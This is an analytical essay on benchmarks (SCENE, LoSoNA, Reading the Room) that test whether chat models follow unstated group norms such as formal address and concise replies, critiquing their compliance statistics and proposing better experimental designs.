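In the third episode, Gemini 3.1 Pro plays Javier, who is investigating duplicate charges in a billing service. The norm is to mark jokes so that nobody takes them seriously, as a colleague does with a clown emoji. Javier checks the logs himself, asks colleagues for account IDs and a test run, makes no jokes, and finishes without a breach. Jacniacki and Bilski present this as a case where the model's default happened to fit the norm. Like the assistant that answers "Thursday at ten" and avoids using a name, Javier never had to show that he had learned the convention.

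### Compliance with each norm

Models complied with one side of a pair more often than with the other. These are the average compliance rates across the six models for names, acknowledgements and answers, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Pair | Higher compliance | Lower compliance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of address | Informal: 0.993 | Formal: 0.643 | 0.350 |
| Acknowledgement | Substantive: 0.971 | Phatic: 0.826 | 0.145 |
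| Answer length | Elaborated: 0.913 | Concise: 0.817 | 0.096 |

The gap for address is by far the largest of the three. Models almost never broke the informal norm, but they broke the formal one more than a third of the time. All six models broke the formal norm more often, by 27 to 44 percentage points, so a single outlier doesn't explain the average gap.

Still, the models' compliance in the formal chats averaged 0.643, whereas a model that used first names everywhere would have scored close to zero. Some of that compliance may come from replies that addressed nobody, since the judge can label a message a breach only if it visibly violates the norm. If the same rates held in the housing committee, the assistant would get Mrs Adeyemi's name wrong about one time in three.

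The other two gaps are smaller, and they fit the earlier evidence. In NC-Bench, models gave a further answer to about one in five closing signals, and in SCENE, the models broke the norm of phatic replies 17 per cent of the time. The tests are too different for the similar figures to mean much. But SCENE's models sometimes added content that the group didn't want, even though they could see other members following the norm and could comply with just an emoji.

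Models complied more with the norm for elaborated answers than with the norm for concise ones, even though the instructions always asked for short messages. That request should have made the concise norm easier to follow and the elaborated one harder, so the gap might have been wider without it.

All three gaps fit, in their direction, Jacniacki and Bilski's explanation that a default register overrides the local norm, but they can't show whether a model detected the norm first.

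### Repair after a sanction and learning from others

SCENE also measures two kinds of adaptation within an episode, one of which is whether a model responds to disapproval. After a sanction, Claude Opus 4.7 repaired its breach 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 57.6 per cent for Mistral Medium 3.1, a substantial difference. The absolute figures are harder to interpret, because a model might have complied on its next message without the sanction, as Opus 4.7 may have done when it played Julian. Breaches that drew no sanction would give a baseline, but SCENE counts even ignoring a breach as a sanction.

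The other measure is whether a model learns from what its peers do. For each model, Jacniacki and Bilski correlated the number of demonstrations before a point in the conversation with the breaches after it. If a model learns by watching, the correlation should be negative, with more demonstrations followed by fewer breaches. It was −0.334 for Claude Opus 4.7, −0.243 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and close to zero for the other four.

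Both correlations are modest. If they are ordinary linear correlations, the number of demonstrations accounts for about 11 per cent of the variation in Opus 4.7's breaches and about 6 per cent in Gemini's. The personas also have more chances to demonstrate some norms than others, which could produce some correlation without any learning.

A model can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. Mistral Medium 3.1 repaired more than half of its breaches after a sanction, yet its breaches had almost no relation to how many demonstrations it had seen. In the housing committee, an assistant like this might switch to "Mrs Adeyemi" after an awkward silence or a correction, but it would learn little from a dozen earlier messages that used surnames. If it learned only from corrections, it would have to offend someone before it adapted.

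Jacniacki and Bilski conclude that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 "adapt to implicit norms significantly more" than the open-weight models they tested, which anyone can download and run. But the two leaders date from 2026 and Llama 3.3-70B from 2024, so the difference may come from the models' age rather than their openness. The size of the advantage also depends on the measure. The two leaders responded more to demonstrations, but like the other four models, they broke the formal norm at least 27 points more often than the informal one.

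### How well the simulation followed its scripts

A model can learn a norm from a simulated group only if the group's members follow it. The personas in SCENE broke their own norm 2.1 per cent of the time, so when a model called someone by first name in a formal chat, it was rarely copying a persona's mistake.

The sanctions were less reliable, taking only the assigned form in 71.6 per cent of cases. In the rest, a group that was supposed to ignore a breach might, for example, have remarked on it. This doesn't affect breaches that came before any sanction, but it makes the effects of silence, emoji and open correction hard to compare. It may also distort the repair rates. Jacniacki and Bilski told the judge to label a message as a sanction only if it used the assigned form, so the judge may have missed some disapproval that a model did respond to.

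An auditor checked each episode for these faults and marked it valid if the personas had followed the norm, used the right sanction and completed any precedent in time. Jacniacki and Bilski excluded invalid episodes from the main results and reported partly valid ones separately.

Gemini 3 Flash was also the auditor, so the same model wrote the scenarios, played the personas, judged the transcripts and checked the simulation. If its standard for a concise answer was wrong, it could write that standard into the personas' instructions, mark the subject model by it and then approve the episode. This risk is smaller for address, where a first name is easy to recognise, than for answer length or humour. Gemini 3.1 Pro may also have an advantage, because it comes from the same developer and may share some of the judge's standards for what sounds appropriate.

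Readers would need more transcripts than the three in the paper to check more of the judge's labels. In mid-June 2026, Humalike's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, listed one dataset, which contained no SCENE episodes.

### Later models

Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Claude model in SCENE, was about a month old when Jacniacki and Bilski published their results. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, gives its release date as 16 April 2026. Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June.

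There appear to be no published SCENE results for Fable 5 or any later model. *LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) tested Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but with fixed transcripts and a different set of norms, so its scores can't be used to tell whether the gap between formal and informal address has narrowed since Opus 4.7.

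## What an asymmetry between opposing norms can and cannot show

In SCENE, models followed the norm of informal address 99.3 per cent of the time and the norm of formal address 64.3 per cent of the time. From this gap and two smaller ones, Jacniacki and Bilski conclude that "some failures come from default assistant behavior overriding the local norm". That may well be true, but two compliance rates can't establish it by themselves. The argument needs several steps, most of them unstated:

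1. Both norms are equally easy to infer from the other members' messages.
2. The chats test both norms equally often.
3. The judge applies both norms equally strictly.
4. Models comply with one norm more than with the other.
5. Therefore a default in the models overrode the norm they broke more often.
6. That default came from training the models as assistants.

SCENE measured only the difference in compliance between opposing norms. Inferring a default from that difference requires assuming that the norms are equally easy to follow, equally frequent and equally strict, and SCENE's own materials give reasons to doubt all three assumptions. Attributing the default to assistant training has even less support, because all six models had already been through post-training and the experiment included no base model for comparison.

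### What a fixed style cannot do

Compliance rates under opposing norms can show that a model adapts to its group. A model that ignores its group and uses first names with a fixed probability p complies with the informal norm at a rate of p and with the formal norm at a rate of 1 − p, so the two rates add up to 1 whatever p is. The models' actual rates add up to 1.64 for address, 1.80 for acknowledgements and 1.73 for answer length. If every action had to satisfy exactly one of the two norms, no fixed style could have produced these totals, so the models must have adapted to some extent.

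The condition that no reply can satisfy both norms is hard to meet. "Thursday at ten" satisfies both norms of address because it contains no form of address. If a model often replies this way, its compliance rates under the two norms can add up to more than 1 even if it doesn't adapt at all.

### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception and judgement, separates sensitivity from bias, which a single score mixes together. Sensitivity is how well an observer tells two situations apart, and bias is a tendency towards one response in both. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a test of when a model should call a software tool. Two small models had almost the same accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while the other called it most of the time, including in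 many cases where it shouldn't have.

The same analysis fits SCENE's pairs, if formal chats count as the signal and formal behaviour as the response. The hit rate H is then the rate of formal behaviour in formal chats, 0.643. The false-alarm rate F is the rate of formal behaviour in informal chats, which is 1 − 0.993 = 0.007. The standard formulas are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Since z(0.643) is 0.37 and z(0.007) is −2.46, d′ is about 2.8 and c about 1.05. A d′ of zero would mean that the models behaved the same way in both kinds of chat. A c of zero would mean no lean either way, and the positive value means reluctance to be formal. Treating phatic replies and concise answers as the response in the other two pairs gives these figures:

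| Pair | H | F | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) | Odds that would justify the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal, against informal | 0.643 | 0.007 | 2.8 | 1.05 | 19 to 1 |
| Phatic, against substantive | 0.826 | 0.029 | 2.8 | 0.48 | 3.9 to 1 |
| Concise, against elaborated | 0.817 | 0.087 | 2.3 | 0.23 | 1.7 to 1 |

These numbers are an illustration calculated from averages over six models, and Jacniacki and Bilski report no such analysis. At face value, they support the idea of an override. The models seem to distinguish formal from informal groups about as well as they distinguish the two kinds of acknowledgement, and to do worse with formal address because they are more strongly biased against it.

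The last column complicates this reading. An observer who wants to be right as often as possible should lean towards whichever situation is more common. In this model the best value of c is ln(odds)/d′, so a given lean is ideal when the odds are e^(d′ × c). For address those odds are about 19, so the models' lean would be ideal for someone who met 19 informal chats for every formal one. That ratio could be about right among students, friends and software teams, the kinds of group that SCENE simulates. A breach might then reflect a reasonable expectation of informality that a few titles had not yet overturned, which is a different failing from persisting in a habit.

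Models change their judgments when told how common something is. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six base models and their post-trained versions to judge whether German texts came from a person or an AI, and told them what share of the texts each source had written. An ideal observer would shift its odds by exactly the amount those shares imply. The base models shifted theirs by less, and most of the post-trained models by more. Nobody appears to have told a model how common titles are in chats before testing which form of address it uses.

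The formulas also assume that the evidence is equally variable in both situations, which may be false for language models. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three models on factual questions and found unequal variability in all 42 conditions, with a greater inequality in the two instruction-tuned models than in the base model. SCENE provides only one pair of rates for each pair of norms, which is too little to check the assumption, so the difference between a d′ of 2.8 and one of 2.3 deserves little weight. The three biases can't be ranked by c either, because, as Dong and colleagues point out, c depends on a benchmark's mix of examples when its labels are only right or wrong. For example, adding chats in which the titles were unmistakable would lower c for address without any change in the models.

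### Replies that address nobody

A larger problem is that the compliance rates probably count single actions rather than whole episodes, though Jacniacki and Bilski give no explicit formula. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Medium 3.1 each received a sanction in between 547 and 573 of their 1,000 episodes. The judge found a sanction in over 99 per cent of the episodes that contained a breach, so only about 44 per cent of these models' episodes were free of breaches. The six published compliance rates average 0.86. If they referred to whole episodes, the other eight norms would have to average about 0.12 to bring the overall average down to 0.44, which is hard to believe.

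Suppose a model addresses nobody in 64 per cent of its actions (including emoji reactions and silences) and uses a first name in the other 36 per cent. If every action without a name counts as compliant, the model will score 1.00 in the informal chats and 0.64 in the formal ones. These scores nearly match the real averages of 0.993 and 0.643, even though the model never adapts to the chat. The d′ of 2.8 would then be an artefact of scoring actions without a name as formal in the formal chats and informal in the informal ones.

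More generally, if a share q of actions names nobody, the share of formal address among the remaining actions in formal chats is (0.643 − q) / (1 − q). The table shows how quickly this changes the picture, assuming that q is the same in both kinds of chat:

| Actions that name nobody | Formal address when the model does name someone | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64% | 2.8 |
| 30% | 49% | 2.3 |
| 50% | 29% | 1.6 |
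| 60% | 11% | 0.9 |
| 64% | About 0% | None |

These are illustrations too, but the high values of q are realistic. In the three episodes that Jacniacki and Bilski print, the tested models write 26 messages, and 21 of them (81 per cent) don't visibly name anyone, though some messages appear in shortened form. None of the three episodes tests address. If the same share held in formal chats, a model that used a first name whenever it named someone would score 0.81, which is higher than the real models scored. Perhaps the real models used names more often in those chats, or perhaps the judge marked them down for casual phrasing as well as for names. A printed episode with formal address would help to settle this.

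The other pairs have the same weakness. For example, the norm of concise answers didn't apply to most of what Silas wrote about the cabin trip. Messages to which a norm doesn't apply can raise compliance with either norm in a pair, and not necessarily by the same amount.

### Rival explanations in SCENE's materials

A model that adapts perfectly could also show a gap. SCENE prompts the tested model after every message or reaction from a persona, so the model may have to act before it has seen anyone follow the norm. In the episode about the server fault, Julian writes two of his eight messages before the first demonstration that the judge labels. If a model names someone in each of eight messages, uses first names in the first two and follows the group from then on, it will score 1.00 in an informal chat and 0.75 in a formal one. The two breaches in the formal chat are reasonable guesses,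 not overrides. The compliance rates alone can't distinguish this model from one that never learns.

Jacniacki and Bilski calculate SCENE's correlation between demonstrations and later breaches over all 14 norms together, so it can't show whether Opus 4.7, which had the strongest correlation, learned anything about forms of address in particular.

The evidence for the two norms of address is probably unequal as well. Gemini 3 Flash writes the cast list and opening messages without knowing the norm, and in the printed episodes everyone appears under a first name only. If formal chats begin the same way, a model sees a list of first names, and perhaps members using them, before anyone writes "Dr". It also can't use a surname until somebody reveals one. In an informal chat, all the evidence points the same way from the start. (The paper's main text has each episode begin with an empty chat.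 That would remove misleading opening messages but leave the model with no evidence at all when it first acts.)

The setting could also help explain why the gap for address is the largest. None of SCENE's 13 events is a court hearing, a medical consultation or a parish council, where an English speaker might expect titles. First names are therefore a sensible guess in most of these chats, while a sensible answer length is less obvious.

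The gaps for acknowledgements and answer length could arise partly because it is easier to notice a model doing something a norm forbids than failing to do something a norm requires. A paragraph of praise for the minutes visibly breaks a norm of replying with a thumbs-up. A model can break a norm of replying in writing by staying silent, which is easy to overlook, especially if someone else may still answer. The judge leaves uncertain cases unlabelled, so it could miss more breaches of the norms that require substance or detail, which are the ones with higher compliance. This doesn't explain the gap for address, where "Margaret" and "Mrs Adeyemi" are equally visible.

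Sampling could account for the smaller gaps. The experiment used 200 tuples, or about 14 for each norm, and Jacniacki and Bilski don't say that they matched the two sides of a pair on event or elicitor. They give no confidence intervals for the gaps. In the worst case, all five runs of a tuple would give the same result, so each norm would have only about 14 independent observations. A rough 95 per cent interval for the address gap of 0.35 would then run from 0.10 to 0.60, and the intervals for the other two gaps would include zero. The true intervals are probably narrower. Agreement among the six models is weaker evidence for the address gap than it seems, because all six were tested on the same tuples with the same simulator.

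SCENE's request for short messages tends to narrow the gaps for acknowledgements and length, but it may widen the gap for address. A model trying to be brief may leave names out or prefer "Margaret" to "Mrs Adeyemi". The channel description it should be consistent with doesn't indicate the norm.

Instructions of this kind can create a bias without changing what a model can distinguish. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests under different system prompts. Every model was more inclined to refuse under prompts that stressed refusal than under prompts that stressed answering (average c of 0.30 compared with 0.55, where a lower c means more refusals). The prompts had a much smaller and less consistent effect on how well the models separated safe requests from unsafe ones. The three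 largest commercial models were tested on only about 30 requests each, and refusing a request differs from choosing a name. But the result makes it risky to attribute a bias to a model after testing it under one prompt.

Gemini 3 Flash's default style could also produce a gap between opposing norms. If the model tends to use first names, the formal groups it simulates may demonstrate formality only weakly. This could be true even though personas rarely broke their own norm, because a persona that never addresses anyone by name doesn't break a norm of address but doesn't demonstrate it. The audit should have caught the worst cases, but the paper doesn't report how many times each norm was demonstrated.

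Finally, SCENE has no human baseline. A person who joined a formal chat whose member list showed only first names might well write "Thanks, Priya" a few times before noticing the titles. If people broke the formal norm a third of the time under the same conditions, the models' rate would be ordinary social behaviour.

### Four possible sources of the gap

A bias towards first names could come from pretraining text or from post-training. It could also come from the prompt and setting, if they call for informality in this experiment but not in others. Or it may be an artifact of how the experiment scores replies that use no name and breaches that occur before the model has seen any evidence of the local norm.

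All four explanations predict high compliance with informal address and lower compliance with formal address, and any combination of them could produce the scores of 0.993 and 0.643. The gap appeared in models from five developers, so one company's training methods are an unlikely explanation. The common factor could still be the English of the internet, a post-training style the developers share, or the benchmark used to test all the models.

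### What questionnaires teach about reversed items

Some people tend to agree with any statement, so many psychological questionnaires include reversed items, such as "I keep my cool" alongside "I worry about things". A worrier agrees only with the second statement, while a person who says yes to everything agrees with both. Testing a chat model under opposing norms applies the same idea to behaviour.

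Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave personality and risk questionnaires to 56 chat models. Half the difference between a model's average answers to ordinary and reversed items measures the trait, and half the sum of those averages, minus the midpoint of the scale, measures the bias. For SCENE, the corresponding figures are the rates of informal behaviour, 0.993 in informal chats and 0.357 in formal ones. This gives 0.318 for adaptation (half the difference) and 0.175 for the lean towards informality (half the sum, minus 0.5). The calculation is simpler than signal detection, but it has the same problem with replies that name nobody.

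On the personality questionnaire, bias accounted for 81 to 90 per cent of the variation between models, compared with 9 to 16 per cent of the variation between people. Reversed items made the bias clear but not its cause. Meyer and colleagues doubt that the cause is eagerness to please, because some models tended to give high ratings and others low ones. They tested no base models and leave the question open.

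*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) also reports a bias without identifying its source. Five models answered questions about legal texts that were each worded in several ways, including "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" In English, the models leaned towards "no" in nearly every version, even where "no" meant agreement. In German and Polish, they showed no consistent pattern. Because the bias changes with the language of the question, it is hard to describe as a general habit of the models. SCENE's chats are all in English, so they cannot show whether its asymmetry also changes with language.

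Even people can give the same answers for different reasons. Van Sonderen, Sanderman and Coyne (2013), in *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items*, studied a fatigue questionnaire completed by 700 patients. A patient who agrees with both "I feel fit" and "I feel tired" may tend to agree with everything, may have read carelessly, or may have found the wording confusing. Nieto, Garrido and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores*, constructed a case in which carelessness and difficulty with the wording produce the same ten answers. They also simulated many respondents and found that adding a term for such effects made their statistical model fit much better but brought its estimates no closer to the respondents' true scores.

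These causes have close parallels in the committee's chat. An assistant that writes "Margaret" may have missed the surnames, which resembles careless reading, or noticed them but been unsure whether the convention applied to a newcomer or a machine, which resembles confusion. Neither is an override in the strong sense, though both would produce the same transcript as one.

Separating the possible causes of an asymmetry usually takes another test condition. Dong and colleagues found that most models were reluctant to approve an action. They also asked the question in reverse ("Is using the tool a mistake?"), so that "no" meant approval. In four of the 16 models tested this way, the reluctance was mostly a bias toward the word "no". The other 12 remained cautious about acting with both wordings.

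### A better design

A stronger test of address would use one chat written in two versions that differ only in the names used. In one, Mr Kowalski asks Mrs Adeyemi about the boiler, and in the other, Piotr asks Margaret. Both versions would give everyone's title and full name in the member list and contain the same number of demonstrations before the assistant's turn. Dong and colleagues built a similar test by pairing a humidifier and a dehumidifier with a very dry room and a dangerously wet one, so the same knowledge was needed throughout and only the state of the room changed the answer. Fixed transcripts, which Winiarek and colleagues use in LoSoNA, would also give every model the same evidence.

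A third version would have the same messages with no forms of address, to measure the default directly. If the assistant uses a first name in 90 per cent of the replies where it names someone in this version, and in 40 per cent when the members use titles, then the titles have a large effect, but the assistant still often overrides the convention. If it uses a first name in 40 per cent of such replies in both versions, the titles have no effect, and its default is much weaker than the breaches suggested.

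The last message should be hard to answer without naming someone. For example, Mrs Adeyemi might ask the assistant to post a reminder to Dr Lindgren about letting the inspector in. Researchers would then calculate compliance only from replies that name someone, and report the others separately. A simple program could recognise titles and first names, so no LLM judge would be needed for them. Phatic replies and answer length would still need one, preferably from a different developer than the simulator and checked against human labels. With 200 matched chats instead of about 14 tuples per norm, the worst-case margin of error for the address gap would fall from about 25 percentage points to 7.

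In some of the chats, a person should take the assistant's place, with the same transcript and the same request. The other members could also say whether a breach bothered them. Some of the people who told Lucy and colleagues that systems shouldn't adapt held firm views about correct language, so a breach that a judge counts may not trouble the group.

To find where a default comes from, researchers would need the base and post-trained versions of the same model, both continuing the same plain transcript. Laubrock's study shows why guessing is unsafe. On average, post-training made the models' answers worse at telling human from AI writing, lowering d′ by 0.34, but it improved several models' judgements about whether negated statements were true. For two models, the developers had released versions from each stage of training, and Laubrock could trace the change in the authorship judgements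 to the stage at which a model learns to imitate example dialogues. The same comparison for address, run under several system prompts, would give the four possible sources different predictions:

| Source of the gap | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Pretraining text | The base model already breaks the formal norm more often |
| Post-training | The gap appears or grows in the post-trained version |
| Prompt and setting | The gap changes when the prompt no longer asks for short messages, or when the chat belongs to a more formal group |
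| Measurement | The gap shrinks when only named replies made after a demonstration count |

This design would still not show whether a model that wrote "Margaret" had detected the surnames. Researchers could ask a separate copy of the model how the members address one another, but the question would draw attention to the names. Laubrock instead trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal states, and these separated human from AI texts well even where the model's own answers did not. If a probe could identify the committee as formal just before the assistant wrote "Margaret", it would be much less likely that the model had failed to detect the surnames. This evidence would not be conclusive, because a probe can find information that a model never uses in choosing its reply.

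## Fixed transcripts and invented norms

In SCENE's live simulation, one model may get four demonstrations before it acts while another gets none, and the gaps that Jacniacki and Bilski found between opposing norms average over these differences. Researchers can remove these differences by fixing the conversation in advance, as Winiarek and colleagues did in LoSoNA. They can also weaken the influence of trained habits by inventing norms that are new to every model, as Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) did in *Reading the Room*.

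### One reply to a fixed transcript

LoSoNA consists of 38 synthetic group chats in English, each 20 to 34 turns long. In two or three turns, a member follows an unstated norm, and nearly everything else is ordinary chat. The last message is the elicitor. The subject model sees a description of the channel, short biographies of the members (including the one it plays) and the transcript, and then writes one message. Because nobody reacts to that message, the score can't depend on how simulated members behave afterwards, but the model also can't learn from disapproval.

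One of the chats belongs to a team of software engineers who answer basic how-to questions by pointing to a document. When Marcus asks for a command-line setting, Chloe names the file that explains it, and Elena and Javi later answer two other questions the same way. Javi then asks which category to use for the education stipend. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was playing a colleague called Tariq and had been told that the chat might contain a pattern, wrote, "That's documented in the HR wiki under the expense reimbursement guidelines." The judge marked this as compliance. Qwen2.5-72B, without the hint, named a category, and the judge marked this as a breach. Neither that category nor the wiki page appears in the printed lines, so both models may have made up their answers.

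This is much less evidence than the dozen messages using surnames that the housing committee's assistant had. It is also ambiguous, since Chloe, Elena and Javi may have pointed to documents because they didn't know the answers. Winiarek and colleagues chose the scenarios by hand and kept only those with clear demonstrations, but they didn't have other people take the test, so nobody knows how often a human newcomer would pick up a norm from three examples spread over 27 turns.

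### The no-demonstration control

To find out whether a model has adapted, researchers need to know what it would have written without the demonstrations. While building the benchmark, Winiarek and colleagues made a second version of each candidate scenario, with the same final message but no demonstrations, and had Gemini 3 Pro Preview answer it. They dropped the candidate if the answer already complied with the norm. For example, they would have dropped the stipend scenario if Gemini had sent Javi to the HR wiki without seeing others do something similar.

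The control removes easy successes like that of Javier in SCENE, who complied with a norm about jokes by never making one. It also lowers scores. A model that ignored the transcripts and answered as Gemini 3 Pro Preview did would score close to zero, because the benchmark contains only scenarios in which such answers fail. A score of 33 per cent therefore doesn't mean that a model would follow a third of the norms it met in real chats.

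It also doesn't mean that the model adapted in a third of the scenarios. The control used only one model's answers, and GPT-5.5 or Llama might follow some of the 38 norms by default. Winiarek and colleagues don't report how the eight tested models answered without demonstrations, so we can't measure how much the models adapted. Occasionally the wording of a reply gives a clue about whether a model adapted. In a chat where bystanders defend anyone under attack, Qwen2.5-72B complied by writing "We're here to support each other", which another member had written earlier in the same situation.

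Despite this gap, LoSoNA gets closer to identifying overrides than SCENE does, because at least one model's default is known to conflict with the norms. When Gemini 3.1 Pro breaches a norm, the breach probably meets all three conditions for an override, if the model's default resembles its predecessor's. Whether the other seven models' defaults conflict with the norms is a guess.

Some of the surviving norms are nearly opposites. Under one, members respond to bad news with a practical question and no sympathy, while under another they commiserate and offer no solutions. Gemini must have broken both when it saw no demonstrations, presumably because it tends to offer sympathy and advice together. In SCENE's pairs, a fixed habit was supposed to suit one side and fail on the other. A habit of combining sympathy and advice fails on both, so comparing the two scores might show no asymmetry.

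### A hint that a pattern exists

Winiarek and colleagues gave each model four versions of the instructions. The plain prompt only asks for the next message. The second also tells the model to reply to the latest message and use the earlier chat to understand the situation. The third also mentions tone, relationships and "local habits". The last contains the hint that "there may be a repeated local pattern or norm present in the conversation." None of the prompts includes the norm itself. Each model answered every scenario three times under each prompt, and a scenario counted as a success if at least two of the three replies followed the norm.

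Averaged over the eight models, accuracy was 33.2 per cent with the plain prompt, 32.6 and 32.2 per cent with the next two, and 46.1 per cent with the hint. The average hides large differences between models (all figures are percentages of the 38 scenarios):

| Model | Plain prompt | Local habits mentioned | Possible norm mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.8 | 47.4 | 84.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.4 | 44.7 | 81.6 |
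| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36.8 | 34.2 | 47.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.2 | 26.3 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 28.9 | 28.9 | 36.8 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 21.1 | 21.1 | 31.6 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 36.8 | 34.2 | 26.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 23.7 | 21.1 | 23.7 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 account for about four fifths of the total improvement. The other six models rose only from 30 to 34 per cent on average. Comparing the last two columns is the fairest way to measure the hint's effect, because their prompts differ in little else. Gemini and Fable 5 each gained 14 scenarios out of 38 there when the prompt mentioned a possible norm. Asking Fable 5 to consider local habits had not helped it at all.

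A model can fail under the plain prompt because it can't infer the norm from a few examples, or because it doesn't treat the examples as a guide to its own reply. The hint helps to separate these explanations because it doesn't say what the norm is, so a model that succeeds with it must be able to infer the norm from the transcript. Most of Gemini's and Fable 5's failures under the plain prompt therefore didn't happen because the models couldn't infer the norm. In the housing committee, the equivalent would be an assistant that writes "Margaret" by default but switches to "Mrs Adeyemi" once someone mentions that groups can have conventions.

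However, the models may have detected the norm only because of the hint, so their success with the hint doesn't show that they had detected the norm under the plain prompt.

The result is harder to interpret for the models that the hint barely helped. Qwen may have been unable to find the norm or to use such a vague hint. During development, Winiarek and colleagues also tried a much more explicit prompt, which told the model to find earlier messages like the last one and imitate the responses to them. They report that such prompts can reach nearly perfect scores, but don't say for which models. The required replies are evidently not hard to write once a model has been told to copy earlier ones.

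In a related experiment, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, asked models directly what they had inferred. In each conversation, the user drops clues about where they live, such as the name of a French shop or a French telephone number, and then asks about a picture, for example what the temperature is. The reply should use Celsius for a French user and Fahrenheit for an American one. With one clue, the best model in each family could name the country about 80 per cent of the time, and with two clues almost always. The same models chose the right units considerably less often, although their instructions asked for an answer suited to the user. When told to work out the user's background before answering, the better models chose units about as accurately as they named countries.

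Miao and colleagues asked about the country in a separate request, so a model that could name France when asked may not have identified the country when it read the thermometer. National units are also not a local norm, because nobody in the conversation demonstrates them. Still, much like Gemini and Fable 5 in LoSoNA, the models could obtain the relevant information from the conversation but often didn't apply it until instructed to.

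### Short answers and uncertain scores

Only two of LoSoNA's 22 norms are directly about brevity. Under one, members answer yes-or-no questions with only "yes" or "no". If the committee had this norm and Mrs Adeyemi asked whether the boiler quotation had arrived, "Yes" would comply but "Yes, it's £4,200" would not. Under the other, which Winiarek and colleagues call extreme conciseness, members give only the fact requested. If someone asked when the inspector was coming, "Thursday at ten" would comply, but adding that the inspector needs the key to the boiler room would break the norm, even if the reminder was useful.

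These rules leave less to the judge's discretion than SCENE's norm of concise answers, under which Julian's single 15-word sentence counted as a breach. But each rule has only two scenarios, and Winiarek and colleagues don't score the rules separately because results from so few scenarios would be unreliable. The set has no norm that calls for long answers and none about forms of address. It can't test thumbs-up replies either, because the model can only reply in words. LoSoNA is therefore useful mainly for its method in studying these three conventions.

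Each of the 38 scenarios accounts for 2.6 percentage points, so the margins of error are wide. The 95 per cent interval for Gemini's score under the plain prompt runs from 21.1 to 52.6 and overlaps every other model's interval. Gemini's gain of 47.4 points over the plain prompt (interval 31.6 to 63.2) is much larger than the uncertainty. Mistral's drop of 10.5 points amounts to four scenarios and may be due to chance. Winiarek and colleagues also counted how many scenarios each model gained and lost with the hint, but some of these counts conflict with their accuracy figures. By the counts, Qwen fell from 12 successes to 7, but its accuracy implies 9 successes both times.

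The judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Winiarek and colleagues checked 100 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 85. In 12 of the disagreements, the judge had marked a breach where the human saw compliance, and in the other 3 it had passed a reply that the human marked as a breach. In total, the judge passed 29 replies and the human passed 38. If the sample is typical, the judge rejects nearly a third of compliant replies, and the published scores are about nine points too low, separately from any effect of the no-demonstration control.

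The Gemini judge might also have favoured Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the main pattern was the same when Claude Opus 4.8 judged the replies, and Fable 5, from a different developer, gained from the hint too.

### Norms that no model brings from training

Chat models already have habits in most of the situations that LoSoNA covers. Wynn and colleagues wanted to know whether models can learn a group's norms when their training is of little use, so they invented 48 mostly arbitrary norms. Members of one group must include a star symbol in every message, and members of another write the made-up word "drendal" instead of "and". A model that follows the "drendal" norm has almost certainly learned it from the group.

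The groups debate difficult multiple-choice exam questions. Two members, both GPT-5-nano, know the norm and follow it, but a newcomer, the small model Gemma 3 4B, doesn't know it. When the newcomer's message follows the norm, the others share their reasoning, which improves the newcomer's answers. When the message breaks the norm, they reply only "No response." Over 50 questions, the newcomer gradually moves from watching the debates to taking part in them.

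In the simplest version, which Wynn and colleagues call the memory-only baseline, the only help in the newcomer's prompt is a record of the last ten debates. The baseline mostly failed to follow the norms, even with a version of Claude Sonnet, and its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30 per cent. The prompt doesn't mention that a norm exists, but it includes an instruction to find constructive ways of restarting the dialogue if others won't engage. That might lead a model to change its arguments when it needs to add a star. The baseline is therefore comparable to LoSoNA's plain prompt, and its failure doesn't prove that the models couldn't infer the norms.

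Wynn and colleagues then added what they call normative modules. A module is a separate set of model calls that edits the newcomer's draft before the others see it. They tried four:

- Direct Edit shows a model some past debates and asks it to make the draft consistent with them.
- Infer + Edit first has the model describe the norm in a sentence or two, and then edits the draft to fit the description.
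- The contrastive module also compares compliant messages with ones that the group refused to answer.
- The theory-of-mind module keeps a record of what each member seems to believe the norm is.

All four methods direct the model's attention to the group's habits, much as LoSoNA's hint does, and all raised compliance substantially. But they also add an editing step and often use a stronger model than the newcomer, so the improvement may not come from the attention to habits. Direct Edit had the highest average, at 61 per cent. Infer + Edit reached 63 per cent with Gemma 4 31B but only 6 per cent with the smaller Qwen3 8B, probably because a mistake in the description spoils every later edit.

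Compliance also varied with the type of norm. Adding a symbol or a fixed phrase was easiest, at 61 per cent. Norms that require control over the whole message averaged 32 per cent, and those that require an exact count 17 per cent. These are some of the rates for individual norms, averaged over modules and models:

| Norm | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Write at least three paragraphs | 0.658 |
| Include the plus-minus sign | 0.654 |
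| Begin with "Great question!" | 0.519 |
| End with a farewell | 0.467 |
| Include a personal reflection | 0.354 |
| Begin with a greeting | 0.305 |
| Write fewer than 50 words | 0.228 |
| Write fewer than 30 words | 0.154 |
| Replace "and" with "drendal" | 0.120 |

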